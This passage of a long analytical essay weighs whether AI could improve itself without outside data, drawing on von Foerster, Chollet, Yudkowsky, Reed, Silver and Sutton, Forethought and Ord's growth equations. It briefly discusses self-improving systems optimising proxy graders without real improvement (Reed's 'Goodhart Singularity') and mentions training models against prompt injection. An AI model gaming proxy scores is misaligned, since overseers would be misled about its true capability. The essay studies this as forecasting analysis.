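dS(system)/dt < 0, so dS(environment)/dt > 0

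Von Foerster then shrinks the shell until it encloses only the system. Disorder can no longer pass to the surroundings, so the system as a whole must become more disordered, even if some region inside it becomes more ordered. If someone objects that this region is the real self-organising system, he shrinks the shell around it and repeats the argument. He concludes that the term "self-organising system" is meaningful only for a system in constant contact with an environment that has available energy and order.

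To say how much order a system has, he borrows a measure from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory:

R = 1 − H/Hₘ

H is the system's entropy and Hₘ is the highest entropy it could have. R is 0 for complete disorder and 1 for perfect order. Differentiating this shows that order increases whenever

H × dHₘ/dt > Hₘ × dH/dt

A system can therefore become more orderly in two ways. It can rearrange its parts to lower H, or it can take in new parts, which raises Hₘ, while keeping H from rising with it. Tidying a library's shelves is an example of the first, and putting each new book in the right place is an example of the second. Pouring sand into a bucket does neither, because H rises along with Hₘ.

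Von Foerster then describes small cubes with magnetised squares glued to their faces. He puts them in a box with tiny glass pebbles, which let the cubes move, and shakes the box. If the poles form the right pattern, the cubes assemble into an elaborate structure. He calls this "order from noise" because the shaking supplies energy but no order.

The thermodynamic proof is sound, but it applies only to a box that exchanges nothing with its surroundings, not even heat. Schaul's closed system can draw electricity and give off heat, so the second law allows it to put its memory in better order for as long as the power lasts. The cubes are a counterexample to the idea that a system needs *information* from outside to organise itself, because the builder glued the magnets on before the start and only the shaking came in after that. They also show how such a system can be limited, since no amount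 of shaking will produce a structure that the magnets don't allow.

In the discussion after the talk, von Foerster gave a different reason for openness. He said some noise is good for a system, because a system that freezes into a particular state can't adapt, and that state may be altogether wrong. This argument doesn't depend on entropy, and it is closer to what worries people about a machine that learns only from itself.

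### Chollet's essay and the "no free lunch" theorem

Chollet's 2017 essay is the best-known statement of the open view about AI. It appears as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in Yudkowsky's reply for MIRI, and under the milder title *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* on the Lifeboat Foundation's page. Chollet's own summary, which Florent Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, makes several claims, some of which could be true even if others are false. Yudkowsky's reply answers them almost line by line.

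Chollet first claims that general intelligence does not exist, because every mind is specialised for its own situation. He doubts that a newborn human brain placed in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea would survive more than a few days, because it has built-in expectations of hands that grab and eyes that move.

Yudkowsky replies that some problems are much broader than others. People can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't, although evolution prepared neither for it. The Moon has enough in common with the Earth that learning from past experience still works there. On the octopus body, he compares the part of the brain that controls movement to someone predicting coin flips after seeing 72 heads and 26 tails. By Laplace's rule, this person first expects heads 73 per cent of the time. If the coin really gives heads 7 per cent of the time, the person will still learn, but slowly,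 with the estimate falling to about 13 per cent after a thousand flips. This part of the brain might not be able to adapt at all, which Yudkowsky treats as an empirical question. In either case, he expects that people at a console could learn to steer a robot octopus, much as they learned to fly aeroplanes.

Chollet also regards the "no free lunch" theorem as proof of his view. According to the theorem, no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. For example, suppose all eight possible sequences of three coin flips are equally likely. If the first two flips are heads, only HHH and HHT remain, so no method can have a better than 1/2 chance of predicting the third. The same is true after a thousand heads, because a thousand heads followed by a tail is as likely as a thousand heads followed by another head.

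The theorem is true, but the argument needs the assumption that all sequences are equally likely, which doesn't hold in our world. A coin that has come up heads a thousand times will probably come up heads again. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, calls the theorem trivial and says that citing it in discussions of AI's limits "is not a promising sign". A commenter in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a discussion of Chollet's essay, argues that superintelligent machines are supposed to outperform humans in this universe, so it doesn't matter that they would be just as helpless as humans in a purely random one.

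The theorem wouldn't support the open view even if the assumption held. If every sequence were equally likely, past observations wouldn't help predict the next one, so a system with a constant stream of new data would do no better than one with none.

The argument does support a smaller claim, that any learner that beats chance has assumptions that happen to fit its world. These assumptions have to come from somewhere. Evolution supplied ours, and developers and training data supply a machine's. This explains why a self-contained system depends heavily on how it starts out, but it doesn't show that the system needs more outside input afterward.

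### Culture and tools

Chollet's second argument is that most human intelligence lies outside the brain. He says that children who grow up in the wild never acquire human language or behaviour, though he admits the evidence is scarce. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have spoken a language with fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. He attributes people's abilities today to books, mathematics, computers and other people. Chollet concludes that only civilisation as a whole can build superhuman AI, and that this AI, like any individual human, won't be able to build a more intelligent one by itself.

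Yudkowsky thinks the wild children are weak evidence. A species tends to evolve to rely on whatever is always present in its surroundings. Human vision, for example, doesn't develop properly without light in childhood, but our ancestors always had light. If a tenth of them had grown up in the dark, evolution would very likely have found a way to wire up the visual system without it. Human children reliably had other people around, so we can't infer from their need for other people how much of their intelligence comes from culture.

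Yudkowsky also replies that even the most talented person could not reinvent the whole art of Go alone and beat a professional, but AlphaGo Zero did so in three days. He concludes that a single agent can get much further than civilisation has on at least one problem, so Chollet has to explain why building AI is different. He also cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who had coordinated online under four chess masters. In his view, a thousand brains together are not a thousand times as good as one, partly because speech connects them so slowly.

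The chess game is weaker evidence than it seems, since Kasparov had learned from generations of other players. It shows that adding more people to a game helps less than one might expect, but not that a player can do without chess culture. AlphaGo Zero is much better evidence, but Go has rules that determine who won. Yudkowsky is right that Chollet hasn't shown that designing AI is unlike Go, but nobody has shown that the two are alike, and one fairly obvious difference is that there is no fixed score for "a better mind".

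Chollet seems right about where ability has come from so far. Modern language models fit his account well, since they get most of their knowledge from human writing. But they also limit his conclusion, because developers can collect centuries of culture and give it to a machine before it starts, which is impossible with a child. Yudkowsky notes that each new human has to start over, whereas knowledge can be copied from earlier software to later software. A capable machine could therefore need culture without needing a continuing supply of it.

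### The environment as the bottleneck

The third claim is that our surroundings, rather than our brains, limit what we achieve. Chollet expects that an AI with a superhuman brain in a human body would achieve no more than a smart person does today. He argues that if raw intelligence were enough, people with extremely high IQs would have extraordinary control over their lives and would solve the great open problems, but mostly they don't. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who responded to Chollet on the blog Windows on Theory, partly agrees. He cites William James Sidis, a child prodigy whose life turned out rather sadly, and says that the individuals who changed history typically had more than intelligence to help them.

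This is probably the weakest of Chollet's arguments. Yudkowsky points out that human brains are all nearly the same design, so we can learn little from the differences between people about what a very different mind could do. The smartest chimpanzee doesn't build rockets, but it doesn't follow that no human could reach the Moon. John von Neumann had an unusually good human brain, but we can't judge from his career how far a brain a hundred times larger and a million times faster would get.

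Still, the environment matters even on Yudkowsky's numbers. In his thought experiment about sped-up AI researchers, thinking a thousand times faster makes progress only fifty times faster, because a bottleneck outside the researchers' heads removes 95 per cent of the possible speed-up. Chollet's claim that human brains were *never* a significant bottleneck looks wrong, since faster thinking still speeds up progress fiftyfold. But the numbers support a less extreme claim, that the environment cancels a large share of any gain in thinking speed. The share would presumably be larger in biology, where researchers have to wait for cells to grow.

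Barak goes further than Chollet. He expects that a simulated population of average people, larger than ours and running faster, would speed up scientific discovery. He thinks the progress comes mainly from continually using tools and knowledge to make better tools, and he doubts it helps to picture this as one mind getting smarter.

### Feedback loops that meet resistance

Chollet's last argument is that many things improve or enlarge themselves without growing explosively. Better manufacturing robots help make better ones, empires use their armies to conquer land and raise larger armies, and rich people invest and get richer. In each case, another factor eventually limits or counteracts the growth. Chollet thinks science is the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI, and says it progresses linearly. Physics, for instance, made about as much progress in 1950–2000 as in 1900–1950. As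 knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and work in narrower fields, and larger systems have more trouble coordinating their parts.

Chollet concludes that self-improving systems cannot achieve exponential progress in practice. Yudkowsky answers that the world economy is a counterexample. It uses its own output to grow, and its GDP has risen exponentially despite all the bottlenecks because people find ways around them. He also warns against assuming that anything with a limit must be harmless, since a supernova is dangerous even though its temperature is finite.

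GDP growth is a counterexample to the strong claim, but it is a weak precedent for self-contained growth. The world economy is a very open system that keeps taking in sunlight, minerals, new people and new discoveries. It also grows slowly, taking about 23 years to double at 3 per cent a year. Arguing from GDP to a fast intelligence explosion therefore requires a reason to think that the feedback loop through an AI system is much faster than the one through an economy. Yudkowsky's reason is that transistors are fast, but that is a separate argument.

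The participants agree on surprisingly little about science. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent progress has been linear and blames human bureaucracies, which a single unified machine wouldn't have. Barak says that progress has been accelerating, because computers help physicists and physics helps people build computers. None of them offers a way to measure scientific progress, so this exchange probably can't settle the matter. Chollet's observation about bottlenecks is a good reason to ask what will run short next, but it doesn't establish how far a system can get before that happens.

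### Reed's "Goodhart Singularity"

In his May 2026 essay, Reed argues for a more specific version of the open view. He accepts that AI systems may soon take over AI research and that superintelligence is possible, but denies that automating the research will quickly lead to superintelligence. He doesn't expect a data centre full of geniuses, largely cut off from the economy, to cure Alzheimer's disease or run a large company. He repeated the argument unchanged in a recording he made in August 2026.

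Reed first argues from practice. He thinks AI systems become good at what they have been able to practise, rather than through a single general ability that improves everything at once. This would explain why their skills are so uneven. He cites Mechanize, a company that makes AI training environments and describes each one as a week's work by an engineer to fix a single observed failure in a leading model. If skills transferred easily between tasks, companies presumably wouldn't need to build them one at a time. How far skills transfer is an empirical question, and Reed accepts that he may be wrong about it.

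Reed then argues that the data for most kinds of practice don't exist. Programming is an exception, because the text of a program is the work itself, and the internet contains an enormous amount of it. For most other jobs, the internet contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary about chess instead of games. He asks how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed, and says we are in that position for most tasks.

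This is why he doesn't think better sample efficiency would solve the problem. A system that learns a thousand times more from each example still learns nothing if there are no examples. He says the claim about missing data is partly a guess, but he is fairly confident that no AI company could tell from its data which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most.

Reed gives two reasons to doubt that a system could simulate the experience it is missing. The first is that the system couldn't tell whether it was improving. He says that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix problems in real software projects. An isolated system would have only proxies like these graders to go by. It might steadily raise its successor's score on a test of how to become president without making the successor any more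 electable. Reed calls this a "Goodhart Singularity".

The second reason, which is more speculative, is that some information doesn't exist until people act. Whether a product is good depends on what millions of buyers choose, and the buyers may not know beforehand. Reed credits this idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek, though he notes that Ludwig von Mises had it first. Reed illustrates it with *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but by about the fifth minute the plan has almost nothing to do with what is happening.

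He also considers a system that leaves the data centre knowing little about the world but able to learn extremely fast. He asks how its designers could have found out that it learns well if, unlike evolution, they had no varied set of real problems to test it on. He differs most clearly from Forethought on this point, because Forethought thinks a learning method discovered on virtual tasks would probably work on real ones.

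Reed concludes that superintelligence outside programming will depend on putting AI to work across the economy and collecting data on how it does. If so, governments are paying too much attention to what companies do with AI internally. The owners of industrial and military data would have more bargaining power than they realise, and AI companies might do best to take over and run whole industries. Reed admits he would like all this to be true and tells readers to discount it accordingly.

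The argument about proxies is convincing, but the board game example is less so. A computer can run the rules of *Twilight Imperium*, so a program could play millions of games against itself, as Go programs do. Human opponents might still play in ways it had not encountered, but it would be much better prepared than someone who only plans. The example shows that practice is necessary, but not whether it has to take place in the world.

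Reed also moves rather quickly from saying that AI needs the world to saying that it needs *customers*. Buyers' choices reveal whether a product is good, but they have no bearing on whether a drug slows Alzheimer's disease, which depends on biology and patients. A company could test the drug itself. Reed acknowledges in a footnote that an AI company could recreate large parts of the economy, for instance by building factories and having the workers wear cameras, but he replies that this would be expensive and would still tie the pace of improvement to the company's involvement in the real economy. That seems right, but the argument no longer requires AI to spread through ordinary businesses first.

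He also doesn't estimate how long any of this would take. Copies of a model can work at the same time and pool what they learn, so 3,650 copies would gather ten years of experience in a day. But more copies wouldn't speed up results that take time to arrive, such as the effects of a four-year presidency.

The footnote about factories also contains what may be his best argument for *continuing* input, which he credits to Herbie Bradley. The tasks in an economy may change in response to AI itself. If AI takes over one kind of work, people move on to others, and data about the old economy go out of date. A large enough stock of experience at the start could in principle answer most of the arguments above, from Ashby's to Chollet's, but not this one, because past data can't describe how people will react to a machine that doesn't exist yet.

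### Silver and Sutton's era of experience

Some people who hold the open view do not expect progress to be slow or to stop near the human level. They include David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) argues that AI will become superhuman in many fields *because* it will learn mainly from interacting with the world.

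Proponents of this view argue that training on human data sets a low limit on what a model can achieve. A model that learns to imitate people can become competent at many things, but it can't discover what people haven't. For example, a model trained on human thought from centuries ago might explain the physical world by spirits or gods. A later one would reason like Newton, without reaching quantum mechanics. People got past each of these stages by making predictions and testing them, and proponents argue that a machine would have to do the same.

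Human judgement creates a similar limit when it serves as the reward. If experts score a model's plan by reading it, the model can't learn a strategy whose merits the experts don't recognise. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from the real consequences of the model's actions. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a teaching assistant from exam results. Users could still say what matters and report whether the outcome was satisfactory, and the system would adjust which measurements it pursued. Such an agent would also learn continuously over months or years, instead of starting afresh with each short conversation.

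Silver and Sutton's main example of what experience can add is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical statements. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. A defender of self-contained improvement could also cite AlphaProof, since a proof checker can run inside a sealed system. Silver and Sutton distinguish learning in simulations, which have clear rules and a precise reward, from learning in the real world, where goals are harder to define. Most of their evidence comes from simulations, but their most ambitious predictions are about science and everyday life in the real world.

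The essay shows that the open view is compatible with a very high ceiling on intelligence, and with rapid progress wherever the environment gives quick feedback, but it doesn't prove that learning from the world will be fast. Reed and the two AI researchers agree that systems need experience of their own, and disagree mainly about how much of it systems can get and how soon.

Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that the pace of the physical world could slow self-improvement. Even if an AI designs a new drug, the trials still take time. An AI learning to prove theorems may get its next result within seconds, while one learning to treat a slowly progressing disease could wait years to find out whether its last idea worked.

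## The intermediate view: automated research that still gathers data

Even if some knowledge has to come from the world, human researchers don't have to collect it. In the intermediate view, AI systems take over the work that people at AI companies do now, including gathering new information. Suppose an automated research group notices that its latest model forecasts sales badly. It could study the failures, pay shops for old records, build practice tasks from those records, train the model on them, and test the result on next month's sales. The group would be autonomous, in the sense described earlier, but would still rely on data from outside.

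Anyone who holds this view has to explain why collecting data wouldn't slow the whole process to the pace of real-world events. The most detailed explanation comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and mainly from Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow there.

### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three loops through which AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, model designs and training data, so the same chips run better AI. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, and the extra chips run more AI. The software loop alone might be enough for an intelligence explosion, or it might stall, and further progress would then depend on the slower loops.

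The software loop needs the least from outside. It runs on chips already installed, and its experiments are training runs, so in principle it can continue for a long time with electricity and stored data. The chip technology loop needs physical measurements, because nobody can be sure how a new transistor behaves until a factory has made one. The chip production loop needs minerals, energy, land, machine tools and a lot of unwritten practical knowledge about factories.

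One turn of the loop can also take anywhere from seconds to decades, according to the philosopher Toby Ord in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Designing a better scaffold, the program that manages a model's tools and instructions, can take seconds. Better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, takes months to design, and a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on today's chips, takes decades. Ord doubts that the quickest loops would get far alone, because a model that only rewrites its own scaffold would soon run out of improvements that don't require a better model. The dispute about data is therefore mostly about the software loop whose turns take months.

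### Data for a software explosion

In its September 2026 analysis, Forethought expects three phases. First, AI companies scale up current methods until AI matches people at AI research. Then a software explosion takes place inside a data centre, and finally AI spreads through the economy. Davidson describes three data shortages a company might face in any phase: quantity (too little data of a kind it already has), quality (data that shows a skill at too low a standard) and coverage (no data on some skill). He credits the division to Herbie Bradley, an AI researcher who expects much less from a data centre than Davidson does.

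Davidson concedes the most about the first phase, when AI research is being automated. Companies have plenty of code, but little data that demonstrates research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running. If reinforcement learning keeps generalising as poorly as it seems to now, companies may have to build separate training tasks for most parts of AI research. He thinks this could delay automation significantly, but doesn't say by how much. So the title's claim that data won't prevent an explosion applies mainly after AI has matched human researchers.

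People who build these training tasks also describe the work as slow. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which makes training environments for several leading AI companies. He says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that human expertise is the main limit. To train a model to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, his company needs to hire expert attackers, and the supply is limited. He warns that "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop". His account is good evidence about the first phase, but little evidence about a time when AI systems are themselves the best attackers available.

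For the start of the explosion, Davidson uses a milestone that he calls AI-human parity. A company reaches it when its AIs without any human researchers would make about as much progress as its human researchers without any recent AI. Since the two have different strengths, he guesses that together they would contribute perhaps ten times as much as the humans alone. Forethought's newsletter version gives the arithmetic in a footnote. If thinking accounts for about half of research progress and computing power for the rest, ten times as much thinking speeds up software progress by

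10^0.5 ≈ 3

and AI progress as a whole by about two. Davidson calls the numbers very rough, but they show that he expects the explosion to begin at a fairly modest speed.

The first objection Davidson considers for this phase is that AI has improved by training on exponentially more data, and the supply can't keep growing at that rate, let alone faster. He answers that forecasts of a software explosion extrapolate a different trend, in which developers get the same capability from less computing power and less data. Continuing this trend requires more experiments, but they can all use the same data. He therefore expects no significant delay from the limited quantity of data.

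This answer depends on what has produced the gains in efficiency. Epoch AI suspects that most of them may come from better data. Davidson accepts that this is quite plausible and that, if better data will be harder to get, forecasts of a software explosion, including his own, have been too aggressive. His answer about the quantity of data therefore makes its quality more important.

### Above the human standard

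Until now, developers have improved their data by extracting what people already know. They filter out poor text, pay experts for demonstrations, and build tasks in which a model has to reproduce software that people wrote. These methods raise data quality towards what Davidson calls the "human-quality ceiling", the best material developers can easily get from human experts or from things people have made. A system that is better than the experts can't improve much by copying them.

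Davidson answers that AI can construct better data itself. A model can produce a better solution by thinking about a problem for longer, and its successor can learn to produce that solution straight away. Setting a hard task and checking the answer is also often easier than finding the answer, so human experts already build tasks they could not solve themselves. But construction takes more time and computing power than extraction, so he expects progress to slow when AI passes the ceiling. He adds that data in many fields have been approaching the ceiling for some time. If software progress in those fields hasn't slowed, which he thinks is plausible, the effect is probably small.

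His next bottleneck is the "paradigm tax". Today's models can work with the transformer, the network design behind most language models, because their training data includes millions of posts, tutorials and programs that explain or use it. If an automated researcher invents a replacement, this material won't exist for the new design. AI might therefore be worse than people at using the techniques it invents, while matching them on existing ones.

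If an AI wrote a paper about its invention and added it to the next model's training data, the model wouldn't learn much from it. Forethought estimates that language models learn from about five or six orders of magnitude more tokens than a person ever processes. The AI would have to generate a large and varied set of examples of the new technique in use, which companies don't have to do today. Companies could also reduce this extra work by developing models that learn from fewer examples. Davidson expects one or both approaches to work, and thinks the extra work will disappear once models can master ideas that no human has written about.

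A reader who commented on the newsletter version suspects that an accelerating explosion may be difficult or impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. The reader reasons that a researcher needs good taste in a field that keeps changing, and has to acquire it from the few results that exist so far. If that is right, inefficient learning would keep the explosion from starting, whereas Davidson expects it only to slow the early stages. His analysis doesn't rule this out, since he says that at parity people would still do the parts of the work for which there is little data, and these could well be the parts that require taste.

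Davidson illustrates the slowdown with a hypothetical software explosion that would otherwise take four months to get from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With a data bottleneck, the steps might take six months and one and a half. Each step takes 50 per cent longer, but the second is still much shorter than the first, so progress still accelerates. Davidson would be surprised if data shortages made the actual software explosion take more than twice as long.

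His reason is that the handicap is about equally large at each step, because there are no human data to help with either the first step above the ceiling or the second. He also mentions a model in which the ceiling makes later progress *faster* than expected. In that model, data get gradually harder to improve as they approach the human standard, so the past trend already includes a series of small slowdowns, which end once AI is above the ceiling. He finds this model less likely because he sees a sharp difference between extracting data and making them.

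### Learning every other job

After the explosion, the AI would be extremely good at AI research but largely untrained in everything else. The objection is that it would need millions of recorded examples of each job, which would take years or decades to collect. Davidson's answer relies on the efficient learning algorithm he expects AI to have invented by then. To test whether an algorithm developed on virtual tasks would work on real ones, he proposes that the AI develop it on coding and mathematics, then try it on very different digital work, such as *World of Warcraft*, specialised accounting software and confusing government computer systems. It would also try the algorithm on a few physical tasks, and keep only the methods that transfer. Humans can learn string theory even though evolution never tested their learning for this kind of transfer.

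The AI would still need some data on each job. Davidson calculates that if a thousand people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience of it. But no recording would follow a project for longer than four months. Recordings of a thousand architects, for example, would show how they draw buildings but very little about which buildings later leak.

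Davidson worries less about the time than about whether companies would share their data at all. For many companies, these data are their main advantage over competitors, and an AI that learned from the data could benefit all of those competitors. An AI company could offer a very high price, but even a deal that would make everyone better off can fail. In Forethought's example, three firms supply bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches and earn $1 a year each. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the firm that held out takes $4 of that because it owns the one thing still missing. An equal share of $9 is only $3, so each firm would rather be the one that holds out, and the deal may never happen.

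Davidson doesn't know how realistic this is. He puts more hope in exclusive arrangements, in which an AI trains on a company's data and works only for that company. Once one firm in a competitive industry did this, the others would find it hard to refuse. He guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion. That guess is less well supported than his estimate for the explosion itself, because it depends on how managers, workers and courts behave, and he has no measurements of that.

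Reed, whose essay on the limits of automated research was discussed earlier, is more pessimistic about such recording. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera, narrated the job and helped the AI when it got stuck, the AI would need months of data just to begin. He expects the first attempt to fail, and researchers would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data before trying again. He thinks such delays could add several years to the process. Davidson also allows time to collect the data, but not for collecting the wrong data first.

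### Bradley's objection

Bradley argued a version of Reed's case in a series of tweets. He and Davidson agree on which kinds of data an AI could lack. They disagree about how complete an AI's data would be, and about whether a company could fill the gaps with one round of data collection after the main phase of self-improvement.

The difficulty, as mentioned earlier, is that an economy changes in response to AI. Suppose an insurer's claims handlers wear cameras for four months, as in Davidson's proposal, and an AI learns the job from the recordings and replaces the handlers. Customers then start using AI to write their claims, and fraudsters learn which stories the new system accepts. The recordings contain none of this because it hadn't happened yet. A very efficient learner would need to see only a few of the new claims to adapt, but it would still need to see those, and its adaptation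 would lead the fraudsters to change again.

Davidson's "paradigm tax" applies the same argument to AI research, where the AI's own inventions make its training data out of date. He thinks AI can cope with this because it can produce the missing examples itself, by trying out the new techniques in the data centre. An insurer's AI can't produce its future customers this way. It could simulate them, but the simulation would be a guess about how people would react to something new.

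Bradley's objection is strong against the idea that AI could finish learning about the economy and then stop observing it. It is weaker against a software explosion, because training runs, unlike fraudsters, don't adapt to what the researcher learns. It also doesn't show that new information would arrive slowly. An AI that handles a million claims a week would receive that information through its work, and how fast it adapted would then depend on how quickly fraudsters think of new stories. The objection therefore fits the intermediate view quite well, provided the AI has already spread through the economy.

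### Ord's growth equation

Davidson's argument concerns whether each step is shorter than the last. Ord examines mathematically what that would imply, starting with an equation that economists often use for growth:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is its growth rate, k is a constant, and the exponent r determines how strongly capability contributes to its own growth. If r is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. Each doubling takes longer than the one before if r is below 1, and less time if r is above 1.

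If the exponent r is above 1, the equation has A going to infinity in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. Suppose r is 2 and the first doubling takes six months. The next takes three months, the next a month and a half, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into a single year. The singularity takes longer to arrive when r is smaller. If r is 1.1, each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before, and all of them together take about 15 times as long as the first.

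To see what r depends on, Ord uses a model from the economics of ideas:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is how productive it is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. When AIs do the research, the amount of labour is the computing power C multiplied by how efficiently the AIs use it. If A stands for that efficiency, then L = C × A, and substituting this gives

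r = 1 + λ − β

The exponent is therefore above 1 only if λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra labour from more efficient AIs outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With invented values of 0.7 for λ and 0.5 for β, r would be 1.2.

Ord notes that this approach models growing efficiency, and therefore growing labour, more than growing intelligence. He also isn't sure that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will go to infinity. A singularity in a model is useful mainly as a warning that some factor the model leaves out has to become dominant before then, and Ord argues that time is one such factor.

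### Generation time

In the equation, an improvement starts contributing to further improvement the moment it exists. In reality, a better model has to finish training before it can help design its successor. Ord therefore replaces continuous growth with steps. If Aₙ is the capability after n turns of the loop, and f(Aₙ) is the amount that the next turn adds, then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

If every turn takes a month, a year contains twelve turns. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite at the end of the year. The same is true if turns get shorter but never take less than a day. Even with f(A) = A², which gives a singularity in the continuous equation, A grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite.

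Ord proves that a process like this has a singularity if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the total gain grows without limit. An early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows how the first condition could be met. If AI does all the research into faster chips, and each doubling of chip speed doubles the speed of the researchers, the doublings might take two years, one year, six months and so on, for a total of four years. The generation times must shrink towards zero quickly enough to keep the total finite. If they are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, they approach zero, but their total still grows without limit.

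The second condition is surprisingly easy to meet, because adding the same small amount each turn is enough if infinitely many turns fit into a finite period. If the generation time is fixed, there is never a singularity, however large the gains per turn. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it quite plausible that growth will speed up while AI replaces human researchers and turns get shorter, continue as a very fast exponential once turns can't get any shorter, and finally level off. It might level off partly because the training data people have, or could collect during the explosion, leaves out a lot of information about many fields.

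### What waiting for data does to the loop

Ord doesn't model data collection, but his result applies directly to it, because any wait for outside data is part of the generation time. As an invented example, suppose one turn of the loop takes 100 days, with 80 for researchers to think and write code and 20 to wait for outside data. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times faster, the turn takes 8 + 20 = 28 days. If AI does them a hundred times faster, the turn takes 20.8 days, and no further speedup in that work can reduce it below 20.

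The wait took up only a fifth of the original cycle, but it takes up more than two-thirds of the 28-day cycle and has become the main obstacle. Thinking ten times faster has made the loop about 3.6 times faster, and even instant thinking would make it only five times faster.

A fixed wait rules out a singularity, but growth can still be very fast. If each turn doubled capability, a year of 28-day turns would multiply it by about 8,000, compared with about 13 for a year of 100-day turns. Ruling out infinite growth therefore doesn't show that an intelligence explosion would be manageable. Ord makes this point himself, and notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

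An automated laboratory could also try to shorten the wait. It might need only half as many observations, run more instruments at once, or collect data for the next turn while it works on the present one. It could also complete several turns between deliveries of data. If the laboratory in the example waited for data only after every tenth turn, ten turns would take 80 days of thinking and 20 of waiting, an average of 10 days each. The risk is that it would have to judge its progress in nine turns out of ten with whatever checks it already had.

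None of this helps when the answer takes time to appear, as in the drug trials mentioned earlier. Safety and other practical concerns can also slow the loop. Transformer mentions a case study by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in hours by playing itself. Developers of the cars followed a similar path but needed decades, because these concerns limited how quickly they could learn from each version.

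Generation time also matters for Davidson's illustration, which assumes that every step lengthens by the same factor, so that steps of four months and one month become six months and one and a half. Suppose instead that each step includes a fixed wait of two months. The steps then take six months and three. If the pattern continued and the next step would have taken a week without the wait, it now takes two months and a week, and all later steps take about two months, so progress accelerates at first and then stops accelerating.

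Multiplying is reasonable for the tasks that Forethought analyses within the software explosion, such as writing better demonstrations and generating examples of a new technique, because the AI does this work itself and gets faster at it as it improves. It isn't reasonable for time spent waiting for patients, factories or customers. Davidson's conclusion is therefore much better supported for AI research in a data centre than for the wider economy, although he is confident about both.

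### Computing power for experiments

Automated researchers also have to wait for computers to run their experiments. In a software explosion the number of chips stays roughly constant while the number of researchers rises, so each researcher gets a smaller share. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson treats this as the best objection to the software loop and says he could easily imagine changing his mind about it. The problem is worse if small experiments are misleading. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and his colleague James Tillman discuss breakthroughs, such as the transformer, that help only at large scale. Epoch AI thinks a handful of these may account for much of the measured progress. Davidson supposes that algorithms might improve only half as fast if the computing power for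 training stayed constant. This would halve what he calls r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. His r is different from the exponent in Ord's equation, but again progress accelerates only if it is above 1. An estimate of 1.4, for example, would fall to 0.7. Davidson accepts that this "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion", a larger concession than he makes about any shortage of data.

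No experiment has settled the matter. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, experts disagree mainly because there is so little strong evidence. One useful test would be to give research teams the same amount of time but very different amounts of computing power, and compare what they discover. AI companies probably already have some relevant records, and Davidson and Tillman discuss the case for making them public.

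## Can computation alone produce new knowledge?

In a software explosion, a data centre would have to learn a great deal by computing on data it already held. Theorems support the common objection that this can't work because processing never adds information to data, but they rule out less than people often suppose.

### The data-processing inequality

The best-known of these theorems belongs to Shannon's information theory. It concerns mutual information, I(M; Y), which is the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces one's uncertainty about M. Zenil and colleagues apply the theorem to a learner. Let M be an unknown mechanism in the world, D the learner's observations, B its background knowledge, and Y whatever it works out from them. Then

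I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D, B)

The learner's conclusions can't contain more information about M than its observations and background knowledge do, whatever method it uses, including random guessing.

Suppose a drug has an even chance of working, and a trial gives the right answer three times out of four. On average, the result removes about 0.19 of the one bit of uncertainty about whether the drug works. A sealed system could analyse that result and simulate patients from it indefinitely without gaining any more information about the drug. It might grow more confident, but it wouldn't be right more often. A second, independent trial of the same quality would raise the total to about 0.33 bits.

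Shannon's theorem is about averages over a probability distribution, so it doesn't apply to a single book or proof. The computer scientist Leonid Levin found a counterpart that does, using Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that a program of fixed size can print the first n binary digits of pi once it has n, so their complexity is very low. For a billion digits, specifying n takes about 40 bits. The results of a billion coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a billion bits.

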